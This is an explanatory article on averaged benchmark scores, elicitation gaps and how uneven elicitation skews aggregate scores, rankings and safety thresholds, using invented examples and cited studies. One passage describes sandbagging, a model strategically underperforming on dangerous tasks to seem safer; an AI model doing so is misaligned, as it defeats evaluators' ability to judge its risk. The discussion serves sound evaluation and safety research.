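# Averaged benchmark scores as estimates of AI capability, and the effect of uneven elicitation effort

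## What a capability estimate is meant to measure

Researchers estimate what an artificial intelligence model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. No single benchmark covers everything of interest, so evaluators often run a model on several and average the scores, and readers take the average as a measure of the model's general capability. But every score depends on how the evaluators ran the model as well as on the model.

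Suppose a team tests a language model on 100 software-repair tasks (all numbers in this example are invented). The model gets one attempt at each task, can read and write at most 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which such models process text), and cannot run code. It solves 41 tasks. A second team gives the same model the same tasks without retraining it, but raises the limit to 5 million tokens and lets the model run its repairs and read the error messages. It now solves 63. Both teams also give the model 100 competition mathematics problems, and it solves 70 each time. The first team reports an average score of 55.5, and the second reports 66.5.

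Software repair and competition mathematics are two *task families*, groups of test tasks that draw on similar skills. A single benchmark often represents a whole family. The *setup* is everything in an evaluation except the model and the tasks: the prompt, the sampling settings, the token budget, the tools, the computing environment and the scaffold. A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that runs a model as an agent. It supplies context and tools, carries out the model's actions and controls when the run ends. *Elicitation* is the work people do on the setup to get a model to perform as well as it can. It can also include *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task. The 55.5 and the 66.5 are *aggregate scores*, each a single number computed from scores on several task families.

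Real differences can be as large as the one in the invented example. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, studied Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Under the default time limit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 varied by 20 percentage points depending on the harness. When they extended the limit, that gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Much of the apparent difference in the agents' capability was therefore a difference in speed.

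### Attainable performance and its budget

The model scored 41 on software repair under one setup and 63 under another, and each is the real score for its setup. When people speak of capability, though, they usually mean the best the model could do if somebody ran it well, and that needs a definition.

Write $P(m,f,s)$ for the expected score of model $m$ on task family $f$ under setup $s$, meaning the average over many repeated runs, since a model's output varies from run to run. Let $\mathcal{S}(B)$ be all the setups that somebody could build and run within an elicitation budget $B$. Then *attainable performance*, or the ceiling, is

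$$P^*(m,f,B)=\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}(B)}P(m,f,s)$$

and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ceiling and the expected score under the setup that the evaluators used, $P^*(m,f,B)-P(m,f,s)$. The budget has to cover preparation (engineering hours, fine-tuning) as well as the attempts themselves (tokens, time, number of tries). It also has to say what access people have, since someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can do things to it that a paying customer cannot.

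In the example, suppose the best setup a competent engineer could build in a week, at 5 million tokens a task, would solve 68 of the repair tasks. For that budget, the first team's gap is 27 points and the second team's is 5. If 70 is the ceiling in mathematics, neither team has a gap there. The gap in a team's average score is the weighted average of its gaps in each task family.

The ceiling cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every setup that a smaller one allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that longer runs can lower performance, but in such cases the best setup is one that stops sooner. Evaluators cannot observe the ceiling directly. They see only the results of the setups they tried, so a valid score obtained within the budget is, sampling noise aside, a lower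 bound on the ceiling.

The definition does not work without the resource bound $B$. Scores would still have an upper limit, since a percentage cannot exceed 100, but we would learn almost nothing about the model from that limit. With unlimited resources, one could reach it by fine-tuning the model until it was in effect a different model or, where a program can check the answer, by drawing attempts until one happened to pass.

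The same difficulty arises in less extreme cases. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's statement of its safety approach, that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation to do. They cite work that raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times with techniques that included tool use and step-by-step reasoning. They consider a rule of putting in more effort, weighted by quality, than an attacker would, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave the right amount as an open question.

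The effect of the computation budget varies by task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, plots scores against the computation a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cybersecurity ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may reflect a time-out or a cap on the number of steps.

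A budget also needs a defined unit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives each agent 100 million tokens per task and counts everything the model reads and writes, including stored context that it processes again at each step. Counting only newly written text would give a much lower total for the same run.

### Whose budget?

A reader who sees a score of 66.5 may want to know how the model performs in the released product, what a skilled user could get out of it, or what a well-resourced adversary could. The same score is often used to answer all three questions, though each implies a different amount of elicitation effort.

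An estimate for the model as deployed should use the product's own setup. The quantity of interest is $P(m,f,s)$ at that setup, so there is no need to search for a maximum. If the product stops at 200,000 tokens and cannot run code, then 41 is the right figure for software repair, and any further elicitation makes the estimate less accurate. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, includes this case. Its safety chapter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for elicitation that matches the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tool access.

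A skilled user can do more to draw out a model's capabilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such a user might try: writing prompts that break a task into parts, connecting the model to a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to AISI, research has found that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from multiplying training computation by five to twenty. A sensible budget might be a few days of work and whatever a professional would pay to get the job done. That budget will allow more elicitation over time, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a widely deployed model may face many users trying many different approaches, and that it is hard to put an upper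 bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Users can also copy any technique that one of them publishes.

If the weights are public or stolen, an adversary may go further and fine-tune the model, which can remove its safeguards. Shah and colleagues include this in their definition of elicitation, under which evaluators look for the score the model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. The EU's Code likewise requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, as well as the expected use. A developer who follows the Code must therefore test at two levels of elicitation effort and may well get two different scores.

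The word "adversary" is still too vague to determine a single estimate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that one model can pose very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state programme, because each already has different resources. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but might not match a nation-state. (A state may also find it easier to pursue its aim directly than to put heavy resources into eliciting a capability from a model.) McFadyen and colleagues therefore use both ends of the curve. Scores at high computation are relevant to what well-resourced actors could achieve, and scores at low computation to misuse by people with few resources.

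Developers do not always specify $B$. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, quotes one policy's statement that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this criterion and wanted more detail on the resources it assumed those actors to have. The principle is sound, but without that detail an outsider cannot tell which $B$ the score refers to.

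On software repair, the invented model scores 41 as a product, but a skilled user with a week could reach 68, and an adversary with three months and the weights could reach 80. If an evaluator publishes a score of 63 without stating the elicitation effort behind it, that figure is 22 points too high for a customer of the product and 17 points too low for someone worried about attackers.

### What people could extract and what deployment could unlock

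All of these budgets are for elicitation by people. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation*, which covers these budgets, puts an upper limit on how far a person could push a model towards dangerous performance by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on how dangerous the model's performance could become because inputs in deployment unlock behaviour that the test inputs did not.

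When the attacker is human, the developer has a red team of testers stand in for the attacker and compares the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely pool of such terrorists and are probably more skilled individually, so the terrorists will probably fail at whatever the contractors fail at. The same test can give both a lower and an upper bound. The red team's score is a lower bound on the best score achievable with the red team's budget. It is also an upper bound on what another actor will achieve, but only if the team is stronger than that actor and made a serious attempt.

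That claim is harder to defend when the methods keep changing. If anyone can download the model, the developer would need a team that could match the whole machine-learning research community, and no such team exists. Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements or repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating it helps only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then still respond to a bad result.

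More red-teaming does not settle the other concern, that the model may underperform however long testers search for prompts. A model may *sandbag*, meaning that it strategically underperforms on dangerous tasks and so appears safer than it is. Testers could spend months on prompts and record only low scores, while some input in ordinary use later brings out the full skill. A model can also underperform without sandbagging. One that learned to imitate people may do badly at a task for which the best strategy is one that no person would use. The developer again uses a substitute, this time for the model. The substitute is a version that conservatively represents how the original might behave in deployment, and one way to make it is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. For this to work, the model has to underperform on the training tasks too, and the training has to remove the underperformance.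 Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

In the notation above, human-bounding elicitation fixes $B$ for some actor, and the question is whether the evaluators got close enough to $P^*$. In the other case, no actor supplies a $B$, and the question is whether an untried input would produce a score well above any the evaluators found.

### Who relies on the scores

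Buchanan and colleagues note that benchmark scores for AI agents influence product claims and research investment. People who compare models for these purposes do not strictly need to know each model's ceiling, because if every model fell short of its ceiling by the same amount, the differences between models would stay the same. Evaluators usually try to achieve this by using the same setup for every model, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that a comparable setup does not guarantee full elicitation, and one shared prompt or scaffold may suit some models better than others.

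Tracking progress over time also requires comparable results, and evaluators sometimes accept low scores to get them. AISI capped its narrow cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. Aggregate scores serve the same purpose across many fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places models on one scale fitted to their results on many benchmarks, so that readers can compare successive releases.

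Errors matter more when deciding whether a model is dangerous, because that decision depends on the model's absolute level of capability. Some governance proposals use if-then commitments, in which a developer promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that these commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and worries that current practice is not mature enough to supply them. An underestimate that would cancel out in a comparison between two models can make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold for safeguards.

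The EU's Code sets one threshold by comparing two models. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older reference model, and so skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, if several conditions hold. One is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability. This condition applies to each score rather than to their average, so a fall in mathematics cannot offset a rise in offensive hacking. Uneven effort can still distort the comparison, because a developer who elicited the old model thoroughly and the new one casually could meet the condition with a more capable model. The Code asks for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error but does not specify its width.

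## How uneven effort shifts an average

The effect of uneven elicitation on an average depends on the elicitation gap in each task family and on that family's weight. Some short algebra makes this exact and shows why neither adding benchmarks nor spending the same effort on every model solves the problem.

### Ceiling, gap and noise

Let $S(m,f)$ be the score that evaluators record for model $m$ on task family $f$. For a fixed elicitation budget,

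$$S(m,f)=P^*(m,f)-g(m,f)+\varepsilon(m,f)$$

where $P^*$ is the ceiling, $g$ is the elicitation gap and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the chance difference between the result of one evaluation and the expected score. Noise averages to zero over many repetitions. The gap does not, because it cannot be negative while the setup stays within the budget. (Leaked answers or a faulty grader can push a score above the ceiling, but that is a different kind of error.)

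Now give each family a weight $w_f$, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of both sides. With a bar for a weighted average,

$$\bar S(m)=\sum_f w_f\,S(m,f)=\bar P^*(m)-\bar g(m)+\bar\varepsilon(m)$$

Apart from noise, the measured average is the average ceiling minus the average gap. The gap in each family lowers the average by $w_f\,g(m,f)$, so a 20-point gap in one family lowers it by 6.7 points if there are three equally weighted families and by 2 points if there are ten. This holds only for weighted averages; gaps affect rankings and latent scales differently.

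A broader set of benchmarks reduces the noise but not the gap. Suppose a model solves about half the tasks in each family, and each family has 100 tasks with one attempt at each (these numbers are also invented). The standard error, a measure of the typical size of the noise, is about 5 points for one family, 2.9 for an average of three and 1.4 for an average of twelve. If every family has a gap of 10 points, the average gap is 10 points however many families there are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a similar answer to the proposal to add benchmarks in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that each benchmark comes with its own undisclosed harness and that harness contributions "do not have zero mean".

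Evaluators observe only $S$. A score of 40 could come from a ceiling of 42 and a gap of 2, or from a ceiling of 60 and a gap of 20. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration.

One way to approximate a ceiling is to look at the best scores that many people have achieved. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate, for six benchmarks, a high quantile of the scores reached with a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of the six, limits fitted to earlier models held well for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. These estimates describe what a given amount of pre-training computation can yield under current methods,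 so they are only a rough guide to any particular model's ceiling.

### When gaps cancel between two models

Subtracting one model's average from another's gives

$$\bar S(A)-\bar S(B)=\big[\bar P^*(A)-\bar P^*(B)\big]-\big[\bar g(A)-\bar g(B)\big]+\text{noise}$$

Only the difference between the two average gaps affects the comparison. The following example, with invented numbers and equal weights, shows how much that difference can distort the result.

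| Task family | A: ceiling | A: gap | A: measured | B: ceiling | B: gap | B: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 10 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 70 |
| Medical questions | 70 | 5 | 65 | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Software repair | 60 | 20 | 40 | 62 | 6 | 56 |
| Average | 70.0 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 69.0 | 5.3 | 63.7 |

A's average ceiling is 1 point higher than B's, but B's average measured score is 5.3 points higher than A's, because the average gap between ceiling and measured score is 6.3 points larger for A. A and B have identical measured scores in mathematics and medical questions, so B's whole lead comes from software repair. A's ceiling there is only 2 points lower than B's, but its measured score is 16 points lower. Perhaps A ran in a scaffold that suited it badly.

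Across the three families, A's ceilings add up to 3 points more than B's, and B's gaps add up to 16 points, so A leads whenever its own gaps add up to less than 19. If its gaps in the other two families stay the same, its gap in software repair would have to fall from 20 points to below 4 for A to regain the lead. Halving that gap would still leave B ahead.

If both models had an average gap of 10 points, their measured averages would be 60 and 59. Both would be 10 points too low, but the difference between them would be correct. This would hold even if the gaps varied by family, though comparisons within a family could then be wrong. If A's gaps were 20, 5 and 5, and B's were 5, 5 and 20, the averages would again be 60 and 59, but B would seem 10 points better at mathematics when it is actually 5 points worse.

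The error also depends on the weights. If software repair made up half of the average and the other families a quarter each, A's lead at the ceiling would shrink to 0.25 points and B's measured lead would grow to 8 points.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six models on seven benchmarks, first with the standard prompts of HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and then with four alternatives. Under the standard prompts, OpenAI's o3 Mini averaged 70.9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 64.8. With the best prompting method for each model, the averages rose to 73.2 and 69.8. Claude gained 5.0 points and o3 Mini gained 2.3, so o3 Mini's lead shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4. A likely reason o3 Mini gained less is that it already reasons step by step without being told to, and that instruction was most of what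 the better prompts added.

The change in the average combines shifts in opposite directions on individual benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 Mini gained more from better prompts than Claude did, and its lead grew from 0.6 points to 4.3. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, Claude gained 14.3 points and o3 Mini gained 0.7, which put Claude slightly ahead. The confidence intervals on the averages are about 3 points either way, so the remaining 3.4-point lead is uncertain. The models can also score higher than they did with the best of the five prompting methods, so these gains show only part of how far the original scores understated their capability.

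### Equal effort leaves unequal gaps

Spending the same effort everywhere leaves unequal gaps because families and models respond to effort differently. The next table uses invented numbers to trace three effort-response curves, which give the expected score after a given number of days of elicitation work. The gap starts at 8 points in medical questions and halves every day. In mathematics it starts at 16 and halves every two days, and in offensive hacking it starts at 48 and halves every six days. For family $f$, the gap after $e$ days is $g_f(0)\,2^{-e/h_f}$, where $g_f(0)$ is the starting gap and $h_f$ is the halving time in days.

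| Task family | Ceiling | 0 days | 2 days | 4 days | 6 days | 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 60 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Offensive hacking | 68 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 37.8 | 44.0 | 56.0 |

Suppose a team has 18 days and spends six on each family. The scores are 59.9, 68 and 44, and they average 57.3, which is 8.7 points below the average ceiling of 66. The last four days on medical questions added little, because that curve was nearly flat after two days. The hacking score was still rising by almost 3 points a day when the team stopped.

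The team could instead aim for equal marginal gain, which means stopping in each family at the point where further work adds points at the same rate. That takes two days on medical questions, four on mathematics and twelve on hacking. The scores are then 58, 66 and 56, all rising at about 1.4 points a day, and the average is 60. No other division of the 18 days gives a higher average on these curves. If one family were still rising faster than another, moving some time to it would raise the total. (With unequal weights, the team would multiply each rate by the family's weight before comparing.)

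If the team splits its 18 days so that the marginal gain is equal across the three areas, the scores still end up 2, 4 and 12 points below their ceilings. The gap is largest for hacking because its score rises slowly with effort and is still far from its ceiling when its daily gain has fallen to the same level as the others. Making the three gaps equal would take nearly 16 of the 18 days on hacking and almost none on medical questions. Each gap would then be about 7.7 points, and the average score would be 58.3. The team would also need to know the ceilings in advance, which it does not.

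The curves differ at least as much in real evaluations. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, and compared the scores with those at typical budgets. The last column below shows the average score gain per tenfold increase in token budget.

| Benchmark | Tokens per task | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
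| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

An unweighted average of the five benchmarks would rise by about 5 points, with more than nine tenths of that coming from FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points, but this doesn't show that models were close to their ceilings, because the budget rose by only about a third and the rate of improvement was not far below that on FrontierMath. HealthBench gained almost nothing from a budget over 600 times larger. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, so its exact size is unreliable, but the contrast with HealthBench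 is too large to dismiss.

McFadyen and colleagues also judge whether a curve has nearly flattened by how much the score rose over the last doubling of the token budget. They count a curve as nearly flat if that gain was less than about 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase in the budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

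Models also respond differently to elicitation effort, so identical treatment can leave one with a larger gap than another. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving, so a tight shared cap holds back the newer models more. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same harness upgrade on 100 software-repair tasks. The upgrade added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and a different model led under each of the three harnesses they tried. With only two runs per combination, differences of 3 or 4 points between models could easily be noise, so the changes of leader are weaker evidence than the size of the gains.

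In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared five models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, and found that the gap between score and capability did not shrink as models improved. Starace had predicted before the comparison that it would, which would have made the leading models' scores the most accurate. On the harder questions, the choice among three scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting those as failures reduces it to 14. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the study does not isolate the effect of the scaffold's logic. Even so, the results vary enough across models to show that strong models can't be assumed to have similar gaps.

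Elicitation effort is often unequal. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter elicitation for the rest. If the extra tuning raised those two models' scores, comparisons with the other models are off by the size of that increase.

A flat curve shows that more of one kind of effort no longer raises the score, but not that the model has reached its ceiling. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made agents keep working until they had filled a set amount of context, the text that a model processes at each step. Scores usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, at points that depended on the model and the domain. In web search, Qwen3-235B stopped making statistically significant gains at 112,000 tokens. For two models, the team also had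 GPT-5 check the agent's work and the agent revise it. Scores rose, most clearly in coding, although the curves still flattened or fell at larger budgets. Treating the original coding plateau as the ceiling would therefore have underestimated the agents. Equal marginal gain can mislead for the same reason, because it compares families only on the kinds of effort that the evaluators tried.

### One setup for everything, or the best setup for each family

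Suppose evaluators test a model on three families with two different setups. Setup 1 scores 70, 40 and 50, and setup 2 scores 50, 60 and 55 (invented numbers). The averages are 53.3 and 55. Taking the better score in each family gives 70, 60 and 55, which average 61.7.

The average of the bests can never be the lower figure. In every family, the best score is at least as high as the score of any setup one cares to name, so its average must be at least as high as that setup's average:

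$$\sum_f w_f\,\max_s P(m,f,s)\;\ge\;\max_s\,\sum_f w_f\,P(m,f,s)$$

The two sides are equal only when one setup is at least as good as every other in all the families that carry weight.

The right figure depends on how the model will be used. A company that ships one agent with one prompt and one set of tools should expect 55, and 61.7 would overstate its product's performance. Someone who can prepare a separate setup for each kind of work, such as a specialist or an attacker with a single target, can get the higher score in whichever family matters to them, so 61.7 is the right summary for them. $\bar P^*$ in the decomposition is also 61.7, since each family's ceiling allows the setup that suits that family best. An evaluator who uses one setup throughout will therefore report a gap even if no other single setup has a higher average. In this example, using a single setup accounts for 6.7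 points of the gap.

Using a single setup need not lower the score if software can recognise what kind of task it has received. A program that sends mathematics to setup 1 and everything else to setup 2 is itself a single setup, and it scores 61.7 if it never misroutes a task. Whether a product could realistically reach that score depends on how well the routing works when users don't label their requests.

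Li and colleagues tested ten models on seven benchmarks in two ways, once with only the tools meant for that kind of task and once with a large shared toolset covering every domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 48.4 with the tailored tools and 48.0 with the shared ones, but its average rises to 51.7 if the better score on each benchmark is used. The first two averages are close because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. The shared toolset added about 7 and 12 points on the two web-search benchmarks, where Li and colleagues found that agents made good use of tools from other domains, while the tailored tools added 23 points on MCP-Bench, a test of tool use. For GPT-5, the tailored tools did at least as well on all seven benchmarks, so taking the better score on each does not raise its average above the one for tailored tools.

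Choosing the best model for each question gives a higher average than choosing the best model for each benchmark. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Picking the best model for each benchmark gives an average of 82.4. Picking the best model for each question gives 88.8, after correcting for the upward bias that comes from taking the highest of several noisy scores. The second figure assumes a selector that already knows how likely each model is to answer each question correctly, so it is an upper limit on what routing could achieve, and users should not expect to reach it.

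### A dangerous family in a reassuring average

Safety decisions often depend on a threshold in one family. Let $d$ be that family and $T$ the threshold. The model needs stronger safeguards if $P^*(m,d)\ge T$, but evaluators see the ceiling minus the gap. Leaving noise aside, they miss a dangerous model when

$$P^*(m,d)-g(m,d)<T\le P^*(m,d)$$

No other family appears in this condition.

Suppose a benchmark averages ten equally weighted task families, one of which is offensive hacking, and the safety threshold for hacking is 60 (again invented). The model's ceiling in hacking is 75, but weak elicitation produces a score of 45, so the model passes as safe. In the other nine families, the score is 1 point below the ceiling. The average gap between score and ceiling is 3.9 points, which looks like careful work. A second team whose scores are 3.9 points below the ceiling in every family reports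 the same average, but its hacking score is 71.1, so it correctly finds the model over the threshold.

Even someone who knew the average gap would know little about the gap in hacking. Because no gap is negative, a family's gap can be as large as 39 points here, the average gap divided by the family's weight. Adding harmless families loosens this limit. In an average of twenty families, an average gap of 3.9 points would allow a hacking gap of 78 points, which is more than the model's ceiling.

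The best way to divide effort also changes. In the earlier example with 18 days of work, suppose the threshold for hacking is again 60, which is below the model's ceiling of 68. Spending six days on each family gives a hacking score of 44, and the division that maximises the average gives 56 for hacking, so both plans wrongly place the model below the threshold. Spending all 18 days on hacking gives a hacking score of 62 and leads to the right decision. It also gives the lowest average of the three plans, 56, because no time goes to mathematics or medical questions.

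Some evidence suggests large gaps in the very families that thresholds cover. McFadyen and colleagues include results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per task. A shared token budget that is more than enough for medical conversations may therefore be far too small for hacking.

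The gap may also become visible only after a decision that is hard to reverse. Shah and colleagues warn that if a developer deploys a model widely without much elicitation, someone may later find a technique that shows the safeguards were never sufficient. In the ten-family example, a technique that raised the hacking score from 45 to 75 would raise the average by 3 points.

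## How rank-based scores, weighted indices and latent scales combine results

Publishers of aggregate scores often rescale the scores before averaging them, give some tests extra weight, convert scores into ranks, or fit a curve that puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. An elicitation gap lowers a model's aggregate score by a different amount under each method, and under some methods it also changes the scores of models that the evaluators tested well.

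### Rescaling for guesses and errors

A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so evaluators often rescale such a test to make random guessing count as zero. They can also correct the top of the scale when a benchmark contains faulty questions that put a perfect score out of reach. If $c$ is the guessing score and $u$ is the highest score a model can reach, the rescaled score is

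$$S'=\frac{S-c}{u-c}$$

Rescaling multiplies every score difference, including elicitation gaps, by $1/(u-c)$, where $u$ is the highest achievable score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. A 10-point gap becomes 13.3 points on a four-option test and 20 points on a true-or-false test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which describes the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), reports corrections for both guessing and score ceilings. The original version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3. If a perfect model could therefore score only 57%, a 10-point gap there grows to 17.5 points.

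Correcting a test for guessing stretches the gaps between its scores, which has the same effect as giving the test more weight and can change which model ranks first. In an invented example, model X scores 70 on a four-option test and 41 in mathematics, while model Y scores 62 and 50. Y leads on the raw averages, by 56 to 55.5. After rescaling, the four-option scores become 60 and 49.3, and X leads by 50.5 to 49.7. The correction is still sensible, because guessing alone earns about 25 points on the raw scale. But anyone calculating how much a gap lowers a model's average has to measure the gap in rescaled points.

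### A weighted index and its versions

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, is a weighted average. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects with many source files | 15% |
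| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business applications | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Command-line tasks in five scientific domains | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Problems with numerical, symbolic or code answers | 10% |
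| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Open questions, scored for accuracy (10%) and for avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

A 20-point gap on FrontierCode lowers the index by 3 points, and the same gap on AutomationBench-AA lowers it by 1 point. If one cause affects several tests, its effect on the index depends on their combined weight. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science are in different categories, but both have the model work at a command line, so a model that handled the terminal tools badly could lose points on tests that make up a quarter of the index.

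*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) calculates category scores from the published results. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. If better elicitation raised its score in any one category by 20 points, the total would rise to 31, so readers could not tell from the total alone which category had been under-elicited.

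Some scoring rules can turn a small failure into a large gap between a model's score and its capability. A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks a single guardrail, and none for a FrontierCode task if it fails any blocking check. A clumsy setup can therefore make a model lose all credit for a task it had almost finished. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, with a few adjustments. For instance, reasoning models may write as much as their developers allow, while other models are limited to 16,384 tokens. As with any shared setup, the gap between score and capability can still differ by model.

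AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which must be converted before they can enter the average. Elo is a scale from chess that rates competitors by whom they beat. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A drop of 100 Elo points lowers a model's index score by 0.75 points. Elo ratings can change whenever a new competitor arrives, so the company freezes each model's rating for the index when the model joins.

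The weights reflect the company's judgement, and they change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 of the index with 60 points in June 2026. By 1 November, the index had reached version 5.0. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The effect of a gap on the index score can also change, even if nobody has run the model again.

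### Ranks and win rates

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of unlike scales by using only the order of the models' scores. They compute each model's mean rank, or its *mean win rate*, which is the share of the other models it beats in a task family, averaged over the families. The next table uses invented numbers to compare three models on three families. Model A's ceiling in software repair is 60, but its measured score is 50 because elicitation was weak.

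| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72 | 80 | 76 |
| Medical questions | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| Software repair, A at its ceiling | 60 | 55 | 64 |
| Software repair, A as measured | 50 | 55 | 64 |
| Average score, A at its ceiling | 67.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Average score, A as measured | 64.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Win rate, A at its ceiling | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate, A as measured | 33% | 67% | 50% |

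A's gap lowers its own average by 3.3 points and doesn't change the other two averages. Under the win rate, B gains what A loses. B moves from level with C to well ahead of it, although neither model's scores have changed. C gains nothing because it had already beaten A at software repair. Unless there are ties, every comparison produces one win, so the win rates always add up to the same total, and a gap that lowers one model's win rate must raise another's.

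The effect of the gap depends on how many rivals overtake A. A 4-point gap would leave A at 56, still ahead of B, so its rank would not change. A 6-point gap would lower A by one place, and so would a 50-point gap. With $F$ equally weighted families and $n$ models, each place lost lowers the win rate by $1/(F(n-1))$. One advantage of ranks over averages is that a single disastrous result can do only limited damage. But where many models score within a few points of each other, even a small gap can lower a model by many places.

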